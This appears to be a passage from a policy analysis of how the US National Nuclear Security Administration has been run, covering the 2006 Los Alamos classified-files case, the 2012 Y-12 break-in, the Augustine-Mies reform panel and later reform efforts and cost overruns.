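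The University of California paid a small part of the shutdown's cost. The NNSA cut the university's fee by $5.8 million, according to SpaceWar. That was less than 5 percent of even the lower cost estimate. The agency accepted almost all the shutdown costs as reimbursable under the contract, though it was still disputing $14.3 million when GAO reported. In June 2006 a consortium that included the university and the engineering company Bechtel took over the laboratory, which the university had previously run alone. However, the department had decided in 2003, before the shutdown, to open the contract to competition.

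### The classified files found in 2006

Four months after the consortium took over, police on a drug raid searched the home of a former contract worker at Los Alamos. They found hundreds of pages of classified documents and flash drives containing classified information, as Route Fifty (2007) reported. Friedman investigated again and concluded that in several key areas the laboratory's security policy was "non-existent, applied inconsistently or not followed".

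After the 2004 scare, Los Alamos had spent heavily to destroy about 15,000 removable classified items and move the other 20,000 into 20 staffed vaults. This made the official disks easier to track, but it did not stop someone from keeping secret papers and flash drives at home. The President's advisory board had warned about much the same weakness in 1999.

### The dismissal of Linton Brooks

Bodman asked for Brooks's resignation on 4 January 2007. In the Department of Energy's *NNSA Administrator to Depart* (2007), he said that officials had to answer "not just for efforts, but for results", and that progress in correcting a series of management problems, most recently the breach at Los Alamos, had not been adequate.

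Brooks did not dispute the principle. In a message to staff, quoted in Government Executive's *Energy Secretary fires nuclear security chief* (2007), he wrote that one reason for creating the NNSA was to prevent such problems, but that "we have not yet done so in over five years."

Brooks's dismissal showed that the Secretary could still hold the Administrator responsible, even though the law barred the rest of the department from directing the Administrator's staff. It also provided the clear accountability for security that the Rudman panel had wanted. But removing Brooks may not have fixed much, because Friedman had found seven other officials partly responsible for the failure to report the data theft, and Brooks's successor would inherit the disputes with the department.

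### GAO's review of January 2007

GAO described many of those disputes in a review published two weeks later. Almost seven years after the NNSA opened, the agency and the department still had not agreed on what "separately organized" meant in practice. Officials at DARPA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, two of the Rudman panel's models, told GAO that their agencies were not separately organized and that their methods would not transfer to the NNSA.

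The confusion affected ordinary work. The NNSA's security office told contractors to demagnetise old electronic media before discarding them, while a department manual required contractors to physically destroy them. The local NNSA manager exempted Sandia from the manual's rule, but department inspectors found that nobody had fully assessed the risk, and Sandia later went back to following the rule. The department had also blocked the NNSA from issuing its own purchasing regulations since 2004. Contractors were getting separate requests for data from the two computing offices.

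The department's lawyers thought the NNSA should have no more freedom to write its own rules than any other part of the department. They also argued that the law's ban on outside orders prevented the two sides from defining their relationship better. The NNSA had far fewer staff for these disputes, with 35 lawyers to the department's 277 and 50 computing staff to its 522, though it handled about 40 percent of the department's budget. Gordon, the NNSA's first Administrator, told GAO that the department could control the agency's agenda by choosing which issues to review and when.

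GAO also compared security ratings from the five years before the NNSA opened with ratings from the five years after. It used two sets of ratings, one from local federal site offices and one from the department's independent inspectors.

| Share of areas rated satisfactory | 1996–2000 | 2001–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Site office surveys | 86% | 81% |
| Independent inspections | 82% | 52% |

The fall in the inspectors' ratings does not prove that the NNSA made security worse, because requirements rose after the September 2001 attacks and the inspectors gave only 50 ratings in the first period and 74 in the second. The gap between the inspectors' ratings and those of the site offices may be more revealing. The two nearly matched before 2001, but afterward the site offices, which now answered to the NNSA, became much more generous than the inspectors outside it. A 2005 review by the inspectors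 found that the site offices' surveys missed serious problems and often lacked rigorous testing, the leniency that Richardson had feared in 1999.

GAO recommended that the department and the NNSA define the agency's status and write procedures for settling disputes. It did not think full independence was necessary. Brooks agreed, telling GAO that the NNSA was so entangled with the department that separating them would not be worthwhile. Another former senior official thought Congress should choose between making the agency fully independent and folding it back into the department.

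### Laboratory practice or government structure

A defender of semi-autonomy could argue that the Los Alamos lapses came from poor laboratory practice and would have happened under any structure. The University of California had run the laboratory since the 1940s, through every reorganisation in Washington, and staff broke or evaded security rules in all three cases. GAO described a long-standing attitude at Los Alamos that safety precautions were too cumbersome and not really necessary. The NNSA's local manager, who arrived in 2004, also thought the laboratory's safety culture was less rigorous than at other department sites.

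This is a good explanation of how the lapses began, but the NNSA was responsible for supervising the laboratory and did it badly. In fiscal year 2005 its Los Alamos office had 9 of the 18 security staff it needed. One of the agency's security chiefs had kept only a small staff and left nearly all headquarters oversight to the department's inspectors, who visited only periodically. Y-12, the uranium plant that protesters broke into in 2012, also had problems. Even the site office there rated most areas of physical security below satisfactory.

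An ordinary office could also have been poorly staffed, so these failures are stronger evidence of bad management at the NNSA than of a flaw in semi-autonomy. But they suggest that creating a separate agency does not by itself improve supervision.

The data theft is harder to blame on laboratory practice, because it happened at the NNSA's own service centre and senior officials kept quiet about it. Computer security was weak in many parts of the department. In 2005 its own testers took control of one site's network and used it to reach several others, so a hacker might have stolen a similar file from almost any part of the department. But having two counterintelligence offices, with no clear rule about which one should tell the Secretary, probably does much to explain the eight months of silence.

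## The 2012 break-in at the Y-12 uranium plant

The NNSA's most embarrassing security failure came on 28 July 2012 at Y-12, the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Before dawn, three peace activists cut through the fences and reached the building that holds the plant's highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb. They were Michael Walli, Greg Boertje-Obed and Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun. Prosecutors charged them with trespassing and damaging property, according to Oak Ridge Today (2012).

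Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. Gregory Friedman, still the department's inspector general, had worked there for nearly 40 years and described the plant to Congress as the department's Fort Knox. His staff began an inquiry within days of the break-in and published *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2012) a month later.

### The night of the break-in

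The activists first crossed an outer fence that ran along a ridge and had warning signs but no sensors. Three more fences, with sensors between them, surrounded the uranium building. Daniel Poneman, then deputy secretary, described this layout at a September 2012 hearing, transcribed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013). He said that if the system had worked properly, guards would have arrived within a minute or two of the first cut in the inner fences.

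The sensors went off and the guards knew about the alarms at once, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. An officer inside the building, beside where the activists were coming in, checked the area with a camera that could pan and zoom. The rules allowed only fixed cameras for this, because an intruder can watch a moving camera and slip past it. The camera showed the intruders, two of whom were already through one fence and cutting the next, but the officer didn't notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside.

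The activists splashed blood on the building, painted messages on it and beat the wall with a hammer. Officers heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance workers, who, they said, often came at night without warning. The first officer to drive up stayed in the car for a while, talking to a supervisor on a cell phone. He told investigators that he noticed the three only when they walked over and surrendered. He didn't draw his weapon, and he let them wander and take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor arrived.

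False alarms explain some of this. Donald Alston, a retired Air Force general who reviewed the department's security after the break-in, testified at a second hearing in March 2013 that Y-12 had switched on a new security system early in 2012 despite known flaws, and that it produced hundreds of false or nuisance alarms a month (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex*, 2013). Guards had got used to logging alarms instead of investigating them.

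### The broken cameras and the repair backlog

A fixed camera covering the activists' entry point had been out of service for about six months. Another device had lost a feature that would probably have revealed them as soon as they entered the fenced zone. Nobody could say how long the feature had been broken, because the plant's tests checked only that the device was sending a signal.

Some of the repairs were trivial. Glenn Podonsky ran the department's Office of Health, Safety and Security, whose inspectors did not answer to the NNSA. He told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that his team had looked at two dead cameras. One took 24 hours to fix, and the other had a tripped circuit breaker.

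Tight budgets were one cause of the wider backlog. In December 2011 the NNSA told its sites to plan for smaller security budgets, and the guard company at Y-12 ended its nightly interior patrols. Maintenance workers also had to install an $85 million security upgrade without extra staff. Podonsky's office found that NNSA headquarters had recommended cutting the number of alarm technicians when the plant was asking for more, according to ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014).

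### How a known fault went unrepaired

Two companies protected Y-12. The operating contractor, B&W Y-12, looked after the cameras and sensors. WSI-Oak Ridge supplied the guards under a separate contract with the NNSA. Federal officials at the site supervised both companies, largely through contractor self-assessment, in which a company checks its own performance and reports the results.

The DOE Office of Inspector General described each part of the process that left cameras broken. Put together, it worked roughly like this:

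1. A camera fails and goes on a daily list of degraded equipment. Contractor managers and federal officials at the site both receive the list.
2. B&W ranks cameras as "security significant" and not as "critical", so it can put off the repair. The Pantex plant in Texas ranked its cameras as critical. The department required work on critical equipment to start within 24 hours, but the NNSA's own policy set no deadline.
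3. The workers who could fix the camera are busy installing the new security system, so the repair joins the backlog.
4. WSI covers the gap with a "compensatory measure", such as sending an officer to look whenever an alarm sounds there. WSI doesn't control the repair, and its officers often find out that a camera is dead only when they try to use it.
5. Federal officials see the fault on the list but think they have no power to act, because the contractors have identified it and put a compensatory measure in place. One of them told Friedman's staff that the instructions were not to evaluate "how" the contractors did their work.
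6. Nobody adds up the faults. The plant might manage safely with one dead camera, but several failures near the same fence could leave a whole area exposed. Neither B&W nor the federal officials did the analysis that would have shown this.
7. The site office sends headquarters a quarterly report based on the contractors' self-assessments. Headquarters reads that the security systems are working and rates the site highly.

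Several people have handled the fault by the end of this process, but none of them has had to decide whether the plant should tolerate it. Sandra Finan, an Air Force general who led the NNSA's review, told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that senior leaders never got to choose between paying for security and accepting a risk, and that people below them had accepted the risk by default.

### "Eyes on, hands off"

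The idea that federal officials at Y-12 should stand back came from the department. In March 2010 it began reforming its safety and security rules, partly in response to complaints about burdensome supervision. Energy Secretary Steven Chu said he wanted contractors to see the department as a partner. Poneman's plan for the reform defined success as higher productivity and relief from burdensome requirements. Federal officials were to watch the contractors without intervening, an approach that became known as "eyes on, hands off".

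Poneman testified in 2013 that people in the field had misunderstood a reform meant to replace box-ticking with real tests of performance. He said the message had changed as it was passed down, as in a children's game of telephone. In February 2013, a senior NNSA official was still arguing that "eyes on, hands off" had never applied to security.

This defence is hard to accept in full. About a week before the break-in, Donald Cook, who ran the NNSA's weapons programme, said that "eyes on, hands off" oversight of the laboratories and plants had been his aspiration for several years. The sites had reported to Cook's programme until a reorganisation that the NNSA announced only weeks before the break-in. An official at Y-12 who left the contractors alone may have misread Poneman's plan, but was acting much as Cook had said he wanted.

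The NNSA had also received warnings from outside its chain of command. Podonsky's inspectors found serious problems at Y-12 in 2008. Thomas D'Agostino, the NNSA's Administrator, told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that the agency had confirmed that everything on their list was fixed, including cameras. Podonsky said the improvements deteriorated in 2010 and 2011. Members of Congress cited a *Washington Post* story about a classified inspection in 2010 that found broken cameras, sloppy maintenance and poorly trained guards. D'Agostino said he typically read the executive summaries of such reports and got a briefing, and conceded that this had not been enough.

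The inspectors were fallible too. In May 2012 Podonsky's office reported that Y-12's systems were highly likely to detect intruders. Friedman pointed out that the review covered only the alarms, which are of little use if nobody checks what set them off.

Senior NNSA officials told Friedman's staff that before the break-in they had considered Y-12 one of their better sites. GAO's 2007 comparison had already shown that the site offices gave generous ratings, and by 2012 the Y-12 office was basing its reports on the contractors' ratings of themselves. Podonsky's office concluded that weak oversight and self-assessment had "essentially blinded" the agency's senior managers, ExchangeMonitor reported.

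### Consequences for contractors and officials

Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within a day of the break-in. By March 2013 the average camera repair there took six and a half hours, according to Poneman. That suggests the earlier delays were due much more to priorities than to technical difficulty.

The contractor's plant manager and chief operating officer retired within 12 days. Six other contractor executives lost their posts. The department also relieved the three top nuclear security officials at headquarters of their duties, and reassigned or removed three federal officials at the site. Disciplinary cases against some people were still under way in March 2013.

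The NNSA put the guards under B&W's control, so that one company was responsible for both guards and cameras. WSI later lost its contract. The NNSA also formally asked B&W, in a letter, why it should keep its own contract. By March 2013 the department had chosen a new company to run Y-12. The break-in was probably not the only reason, because the department had long been working to put Y-12 and Pantex under one contractor.

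The effect on fees is less clear. D'Agostino told Congress in September 2012 that the government planned to make adjustments for past performance under the contract, but he gave no figure. The NNSA did change the terms of its operating contracts across the weapons complex. Neile Miller, who succeeded D'Agostino as acting Administrator, said a contractor could no longer meet its goals for weapons work without also meeting its goals for safety and security.

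Guards at Y-12 were still getting help with their tests a month after the break-in. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that on 29 August 2012, one of Podonsky's inspectors was riding in a WSI patrol vehicle and found a copy of a security quiz that officers were due to take the next day. The inspectors had to stop and rewrite the quiz.

The equipment problems lasted much longer. After a 2004 audit, the NNSA said it would install a system called Argus at Y-12 to connect the plant's alarms and access controls, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General (2015). *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the watchdog group POGO, pointed out that by 2015 the plant had spent more than $50 million on upgrades and still had not integrated them.

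### What the reviews found about the chain of command

D'Agostino had asked Finan to examine how the NNSA organised its security staff. Her task force spent 90 days on this and found no clear line of responsibility for security. The headquarters security office was supposed to be a staff office that set policy, but it had also been acting as if it could direct the sites, which belonged to the weapons programme. A site manager could therefore get instructions from both the security office and the weapons programme, and neither was clearly accountable for the result.

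Headquarters also had no independent way to judge a contractor's work. It depended on federal staff at the sites, who in Finan's view had spent so long there that they identified with the plant. Some people at lower levels saw the problems and tried to report them, but middle managers suppressed the information before it reached the top.

The NNSA accepted Finan's proposals. The Administrator would now give security orders to each site through a new operations office, and the security office would set policy and check performance without giving orders. In 1999, the Rudman panel had admired a similar arrangement at the spy satellite agency. Contractors would still assess themselves, but the NNSA's security office would check their work, and Podonsky's office would check it again from outside the agency.

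The agency's record gave reason to doubt that the changes would last. David Trimble of GAO told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that his office had reported the same problems in 2003. Finan thought the agency had responded to a decade of such reports by doing just enough to close each finding.

Chu also asked for advice from Alston and two other outsiders, Richard Meserve, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Norman Augustine, a former chief of Lockheed Martin. Meserve faulted the split in responsibility between the two contractors, because each could blame the other. Alston and Augustine thought the government should seriously consider employing the guards itself.

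### Too little supervision or too many supervisors

Two months before the break-in, the House passed a defence bill that would have given the NNSA much more autonomy by curtailing the Secretary's authority over the Administrator and reducing the powers of an outside safety board. Members of both parties on the Energy and Commerce Committee saw the break-in as proof that more autonomy was a mistake and that the agency needed more outside supervision. AIP, a physics organisation that follows science policy, expected their anger to affect the bill, and the autonomy provisions did not become law.

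The committee had a stake in the question, because the bill would have weakened its own control over the NNSA. But Friedman also said he had no evidence that excessive supervision had caused the problems he had investigated. Mark Gaffigan of the GAO blamed "ineffective oversight" in testimony quoted by POGO.

Others thought the NNSA had too many supervisors. Alston testified that the agency had too little autonomy to be solely accountable for the failure, because other offices in the department controlled parts of its security policy. A panel that Congress created soon afterwards also complained of "numerous redundancies, confused authorities, and weakened accountability", according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Report of the Advisory Panel* (2015).

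The repair rules give this second view some support. The department had a 24-hour rule for critical equipment, the NNSA had a policy with no deadline, and a contractor manager at Y-12 thought the rule was only a goal of five to ten days. One rulebook would have been better. But the investigations don't describe anyone blocking a repair or two offices giving contradictory orders about one, as we would expect if overlapping supervisors had been the main problem. Federal officials had the list of broken equipment every day but believed they couldn't make anyone fix it.

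The evidence from Y-12 therefore suggests that supervision was too weak, though adding outside inspectors would not have been enough. Inspectors found serious faults in 2008, but the repairs lapsed once their attention moved elsewhere. The plant needed an official who could order repairs and would be held accountable if they weren't made.

Giving the NNSA more autonomy would not have created that official, and neither would folding it back into the department, whose own leaders had started the 2010 reform. Meserve told the committee that lines of authority could be clear under either an autonomous NNSA or the existing structure.

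## The reform panels and the dispute over their verdict

The House's 2012 plan to free the NNSA from much of the Energy Department's control failed because the Senate did not agree to it. Congress then referred the dispute to an advisory panel, according to *NNSA Advisory Panel Wrapping Up Work* (Jacobson, 2014). Negotiators from the two chambers did agree that "the status quo is not working and must not be continued", as the House Armed Services Committee recorded.

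Nextgov's *U.S. Nuclear Security Agency Has 'Failed,' Advisory Panel Says* (2014) listed several ideas for replacing the existing arrangement: a Republican-led push to end the Energy Department's oversight of NNSA operations, calls for more of that oversight, and proposals to move the agency to the Defense Department.

Norman Augustine, who had reviewed the Y-12 break-in for Energy Secretary Steven Chu, led the panel with Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had headed US Strategic Command. The ten other members included John Spratt, who had objected in 2000 that the NNSA law muddled authority by adding a layer of bureaucracy, and Franklin Miller, a former defence official who would argue for a different remedy in 2026.

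The panel gathered most of its evidence between October 2013 and February 2014. Members visited all eight NNSA sites, heard dozens of witnesses and had about 50 earlier studies to draw on. They also looked for habits shared by several public and private organisations that managed difficult technology well. This was a sensible way to collect good management practices, but it could not show whether the NNSA's legal status had caused its troubles, because the comparison group included only successful organisations.

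### What the panel meant by failure

In March 2014, Augustine gave a House subcommittee the panel's interim verdict that the "NNSA experiment" in semi-autonomy had failed. The panel still thought the stockpile was in good order, and it praised the laboratories' science and the Navy's reactor programme.

The panel doubted that the NNSA could deliver what it promised on time and within budget. As an example, Augustine cited the "3+2" plan for the future stockpile. The Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates warhead work between the Defense and Energy departments, approved the plan, but within a month the NNSA said it could not carry it out.

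The final report, *A New Foundation for the Nuclear Enterprise*, came out that November with the support of all twelve members. The Department of Energy's *Corporate Overview Appendices* (2016) reprints it. The panel blamed national leaders for neglecting nuclear weapons since the Cold War, and the NNSA for managing its work badly. It also found that the agency's relations with its contractors had worsened, that the Pentagon distrusted it, and that its staff overlapped with the department's. Of these five problems, only the overlap was directly about the NNSA's place in the government.

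Some of the other evidence concerned funding and leadership problems that would make any agency struggle, whatever its legal status. The panel roughly estimated that the NNSA's plans needed at least $10 billion more over ten years than the agency expected to receive. Congress had passed the agency's annual funding within a month of the start of the fiscal year only twice since 2001. The Senate had also left the NNSA without a confirmed Administrator for 15 months.

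### Two staffs for the same work

The department's staff kept reviewing NNSA decisions even after the agency got its own support offices, so the agency had two sets of reviewers instead of one.

Department-wide rules were one way this happened. Under a 2009 procedure, a new departmental order needed the agreement of a review board. The board included representatives of the three under secretaries, one of whom was the NNSA's Administrator, and of the offices of the general counsel and of health, safety and security. If they could not agree, the Deputy Secretary decided. The NNSA could argue against a rule that made no sense at a weapons plant, but the other offices on the board also had a say.

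The law was also unclear about who made policy. One statute makes the Secretary responsible for setting policy for the NNSA, while another allows the Administrator to set it unless the Secretary objects. The agency's early leaders began writing a manual to define who was in charge of what. They had a draft in 2005, but it still had not been adopted nine years later.

The panel thought all this had made officials timid, and summed up the problem by saying that "many people can say no, but too few can say yes". An official who approved an experiment that went wrong could expect blame, but nobody was held responsible when an experiment never took place.

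In one of its examples from the field, an official described taking direction from five organisations, including the acquisition and project office, the weapons programme, the infrastructure managers and department headquarters. In the other, various officials changed the funding plan for a building at Sandia five times in a year, which often stopped work. The building was for testing a modernised version of the B61 bomb.

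These stories are good evidence of confusion but weaker evidence against semi-autonomy, because the weapons programme was part of the NNSA and the infrastructure managers apparently were too. So much of the field official's trouble would have remained even if department headquarters had stopped sending instructions.

### A bad design or a bad trial

The panel was not entirely consistent about whether the law itself had failed. Mies told the House that the semi-autonomous model was "fundamentally flawed". The final report was more careful and said the reform had failed "at least as it has been implemented". If the department never really carried out the law, a supporter of autonomy could reply that the model had not yet been tried.

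Mies had an answer to this, which he repeated to Congress in 2016. In *Prepared Statement by Co-Chairman, Admiral Richard Mies*, he argued that no Secretary could be expected to give up control of a mission that took more than 40 percent of the department's budget, carried serious safety and security risks, and required the Secretary to vouch personally to the President for the weapons each year. On this view, the poor implementation was a predictable result of the design.

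This explains the quarrels over staff and rules quite well. Bill Richardson had made nearly the same argument in 1999, and Samuel Bodman, a Republican, later wanted the NNSA and the department to work as one unit. Because the two secretaries belonged to different parties, their shared view probably came from holding the office.

It explains poor cost estimates and unrepaired cameras less convincingly. The panel accepted that most of the trouble was cultural, and called structural reform essential but "only a first step". Mies thought Congress had been naïve to expect a semi-autonomous agency to cure the problem by itself. The same doubt applies to any plan that mainly moves the agency elsewhere, including the panel's.

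### The proposed Office of Nuclear Security

The panel wanted Congress to replace the NNSA with an Office of Nuclear Security inside the Department of Energy. The Secretary would be responsible for the mission and set policy, and a director would have full authority to carry it out. The panel also proposed renaming the department the Department of Energy and Nuclear Security.

| | NNSA in 2014 | Proposed office |
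|---|---|---|
| Policy | Administrator sets it unless the Secretary disapproves, though another statute gives the job to the Secretary | Secretary sets it |
| Legal, security and safety staff | Overlapping staffs in the agency and the department | No overlap; the director manages the staff assigned to the office |
| Decisions to accept a risk | Not clearly assigned | Director decides, with advice from support staff |
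| Term of the head | No fixed term | At least six years, subject to the President's review |
| Weapons and nonproliferation chiefs | The Senate confirms them | Director appoints them |
| Senate committees that vet the Secretary | Energy and Natural Resources | Energy and Natural Resources, and Armed Services |

The most important difference is the role of support staff. Suppose a safety specialist thinks an experiment at Los Alamos is too dangerous. Under the panel's plan, the specialist would advise the director, who would weigh the danger against what would be lost by not doing the experiment, and then decide. If the specialist still objected, the dispute would go quickly through a set appeals process. The specialist could no longer hold up the work by withholding agreement.

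The director would have had more power than the NNSA's Administrator in several ways, although people usually describe this plan as reintegration. The director would have had a long term, a say over department rules that affected the office, and direct access to the President on critical issues. The panel could not agree whether the director should be a deputy secretary or an under secretary, and decided that the rank mattered less than a good working relationship with the Secretary.

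The panel rejected a stronger version of semi-autonomy because it thought the arrangement was too flawed to adjust. It also considered three ways to give the Defense Department a larger role. That department already had serious problems of its own, and the panel was unsure whether the department would be willing or able to support an organisation with a civilian, scientific culture.

The panel objected to full independence because it was concerned about influence. In Jacobson (2015), *New HASC Chairman Opposed to Major Recommendation of NNSA Panel*, Augustine said he wanted someone at the cabinet table who could speak for the weapons programme, and doubted that a separate agency would have "enough clout" to get attention and money. He also thought an isolated group was unlikely to reform itself, and that somebody senior had to force the change.

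The panel accepted independence as a fallback. It considered an autonomous organisation the only choice left if the country would not insist on a Secretary who understood nuclear weapons, or would not give the director enough authority. It also recommended independence if there was no significant progress within two years, though it still called this a "clearly inferior" course. In *NNSA Governance Advisory Panel Likely to Call for Strengthening NNSA Within DOE*, Jacobson (2014) reports that an unnamed official who knew the panel's plans described reform within the department as the "least worst" option.

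### Objections from the agency and from Congress

Frank Klotz, a retired Air Force general, became Administrator shortly after Augustine's testimony. He said he "categorically rejects" the idea that the NNSA was a failed experiment, and pointed to its progress in maintaining warheads without explosive tests and in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

Klotz had a point about the agency's scientific work, but the panel had praised the same work. He was judging the NNSA by whether it kept the deterrent working, while the panel was judging whether it could run large programmes reliably, so both judgements can be right. The laboratories also did good science before 1999, so their success is weak evidence about the effects of semi-autonomy.

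Mac Thornberry was a more serious obstacle, because he had helped write the 1999 law and now chaired the House Armed Services Committee. He said in January 2015 that the panel's proposed structure would take the country "back to the way it was before we created NNSA". He agreed with many of the panel's other points, but noted that earlier reports had made them too and nobody had acted on them.

At the 2014 hearing, Thornberry asked the panel how Congress could legislate leadership, since even a fully autonomous agency might not work if the President and the Defense Secretary paid it no attention. Augustine conceded that "you can't legislate culture". He thought that leaders had to set an example and refuse to tolerate people who ignored it.

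The panel's plan depended heavily on having the right Secretary, although Mike Rogers, the subcommittee's chairman, had asked the panel for solutions that did not depend on particular people. Ernest Moniz, the Secretary at the time, was unusually suitable because he was a physicist who knew the weapons programme well and cared about it.

Moniz's own advisory board told him in *SEAB comments on the Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel* (Deutch, 2015) that his example was "not insignificant" in leading the panel to its recommendation. The board unanimously supported reintegration. Its support was useful but not very independent, because the board advised the official who would gain authority. Of the six members who prepared the comments, Ellen Tauscher had also sat on the panel, and Richard Meserve had commented on a draft of the panel's report.

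The board was more sceptical about the panel's proposals on contractors. The panel wanted to end award fees, the part of a contractor's pay that depends on its yearly performance rating, because it thought they drew effort away from the mission. It preferred a fixed fee, with longer contracts for companies that did well. Deutch agreed that the government relied too much on award fees, but doubted that changing them would be enough to restore trust.

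Congress did not adopt the new office. In 2025 the NNSA was still a separately organised agency inside the department.

### Better relations without a new structure

Augustine went back to Congress in February 2016, 15 months after the report. He credited Moniz with better coordination and some progress on warheads and new plants, but said the fundamental problems remained (Augustine, 2016, *Prepared Statement by Co-Chairman Mr. Norman Augustine*). The Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor reported that he still opposed independence, calling it a "very inferior second-best option".

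A joint panel from the National Academies and the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA) then followed the reforms for more than four years. Its first report was the National Academies' *Report 1 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (2017). A year later the panel was still asking for a basic plan, a strategy for all the laboratories and plants. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Should Publish Plan for ‘Entire Nuclear Security Enterprise’* (2018) reported that the panel wanted the new Administrator to "urgently and personally" lead work on it.

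The final report, the National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020), was more encouraging. The joint panel concluded that there had been real progress since 2016. People at every level described less hostility between the NNSA and its contractors, and most of those interviewed at the NNSA and the Defense Department called their relationship "good". The panel made 16 further proposals. One of them, a fixed term for the Administrator, came from the 2014 report, according to the Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor.

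This is the best evidence for improving management within the existing structure. Two of the five problems from 2014 had eased without Congress moving the NNSA. However, the joint panel relied on interviews, site visits and discussion groups, which are better for measuring trust than for measuring results. In 2019, while trust was improving, problems with components delayed two warhead programmes by 12 to 18 months, which added about $850 million to their cost. A review team that the NNSA set up to investigate found underlying problems with management and oversight.

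The agency had meanwhile kept reorganising itself. A January 2023 GAO review found numerous changes at the top level since 1999. For example, the NNSA created an office for infrastructure and operations in 2012 and changed whom the field offices reported to in 2014. Officials told the auditors that the structure in place before July 2022 had made them more effective.

In July 2022, the NNSA reorganised its contracting, project and infrastructure offices again. It set broad goals for the change but no specific results to measure it by. Its policy required anyone proposing a reorganisation to consider whether it was the most efficient option, but not to support the answer with data. After more than 20 years of reorganisations, the NNSA had little evidence about which ones had worked.

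### The 2022 reforms

The NNSA also tried to reform its working habits. In January 2022 its Administrator asked a small team to find out what was slowing the agency down. The team held about 250 interviews, mostly with current and former NNSA officials and contractors, and reported its findings that September in *Evolving the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (Barela, Ho and colleagues, 2022).

The team made 18 recommendations. GAO, which examined the effort in February 2025, found that at least 12 closely resembled advice from earlier outside reviews. For example, the team wanted to drop award fees, as the Augustine-Mies panel had recommended eight years before. The team also found that fear of risk had spread through headquarters, the field offices and the contractors, much as the panel had described.

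Several of the proposals would loosen federal control. Contractors would make more decisions without asking first, and officials would judge the results. Requests would be approved automatically if headquarters missed the deadline for approving them. The team also wanted officials to ask contractors for less data and to review fewer low-risk subcontracts.

That advice makes sense for an office building or a routine purchase, but it is harder to reconcile with the broken cameras at Y-12. The Augustine-Mies panel faced this difficulty too. It wanted fewer audits and less checking of individual decisions, even though Augustine had just investigated the break-in there. Part of the answer is to make late approvals automatic only when the risk is low, as with new furniture but not an alarm system.

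The NNSA turned the recommendations into 15 reforms, and by September 2024 it considered 11 of them finished. GAO examined six that affected contracts and projects. Most of their plans had weak goals and weak arrangements for collecting data, so the NNSA could not tell whether a finished reform had solved the problem it was meant to fix. The auditors also worried that looser controls could make fraud and waste more likely. The NNSA had already disbanded the central group that tracked the reforms and had not decided who would oversee later improvements. It agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations.

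Reformers had complained about this lack of follow-through for years. The Augustine-Mies panel found "no shortage of ideas" in earlier studies but thought the people in charge had failed to act on them. The NNSA wrote the 2022 proposals itself, so it could not dismiss them as uninformed advice from outsiders. It still had trouble checking whether the proposals helped.

### Cost overruns and what caused them

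Large projects continued to run late and over budget throughout these reforms. One example is the Uranium Processing Facility, a new plant under construction at Y-12. In 2014 the project was on hold while officials reassessed it. By early 2016 Augustine was crediting the department with progress on a new plan. But in December 2024 the department approved another revised schedule, which added six years. According to agency documents cited by GAO, the delay could raise the cost by up to $3.8 billion.

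Other projects had similar problems. In August 2023 GAO found that 18 of the NNSA's major construction projects were a combined $2.1 billion over budget and about ten years behind schedule. The agency will also fail to meet a legal requirement to produce 80 plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, during 2030. In January 2023 it still had no complete schedule or cost estimate for making them.

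The timing gives some reason to doubt that semi-autonomy caused these overruns. GAO put the Energy Department's management of contracts and projects on its first list of high-risk government operations in 1990, ten years before the NNSA opened. When Congress created the agency, GAO kept the department on the list and added the NNSA. Mies also told Congress that many of the problems his panel found were older than the agency.

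The department's ordinary offices have had similar trouble. The Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up nuclear waste, shares the NNSA's entry on the high-risk list for its acquisitions and programmes. If semi-autonomy were the main cause of poor project management, we would expect the cleanup office to do noticeably better. The list does not show which of the two has larger overruns relative to its workload, so semi-autonomy could still have made things somewhat worse.

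In February 2014 a drum of radioactive waste ruptured at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground store in New Mexico that belongs to the department's cleanup programme. The department's investigators found tangled responsibilities and missed chances to prevent the accident. Augustine said he had found similar lapses in accountability when he investigated the break-in at Y-12, although the two sites were in different parts of the department and had different legal arrangements.

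The Office of Science, another ordinary office in the department, runs laboratories for basic research and has a better reputation. In 2015 a commission on the national laboratories recommended that the department's other offices copy how the Office of Science planned its work and judged the quality of its research. The NNSA's 2022 team also wanted to simplify contracts by using the Office of Science and one of its laboratories as a model.

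Ordinary offices can do well or badly, and so can parts of the NNSA. The Augustine-Mies panel said the agency had failed, but it praised one part of it, the Navy's reactor programme, and Mies singled out another, the Kansas City plant, for its improved relationship with the government.

The type of work probably explains more of this pattern than legal status does. Kansas City makes parts that contain no nuclear material. The NNSA and the cleanup office often build things nobody has built before, and they have to handle plutonium, uranium or radioactive waste safely while they do it. The directors of the national laboratories similarly described many of the large projects in both organisations as one of a kind in their response to the 2015 commission, which the Department of Energy also reprints.

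The difficulty of the work does not excuse all of the agency's problems, because the naval reactor programme also handles dangerous material. But semi-autonomy seems to explain the duplicate staffs and slow decisions much better than it explains billions of dollars in overruns. A new structure that eliminated the duplicate staffs could still leave the uranium plant six years late.

### The 2026 case for a stand-alone agency

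In April 2026 Franklin Miller and Frank Rose, a former second-in-command at the NNSA, urged the President to work with Congress to take the agency out of the department and have it report directly to him. Their article, *President Trump should secure America’s nuclear future*, thus argued for the option that Miller's panel had called clearly inferior.

They argued that Congress had designed the NNSA to maintain an existing stockpile, but that Russia and China were now expanding their forces and the United States had to build new weapons. They blamed the agency's caution on 25 years of valuing compliance over speed. They thought the department made this worse because its leaders also had to deal with climate policy, energy programmes and cleanup.

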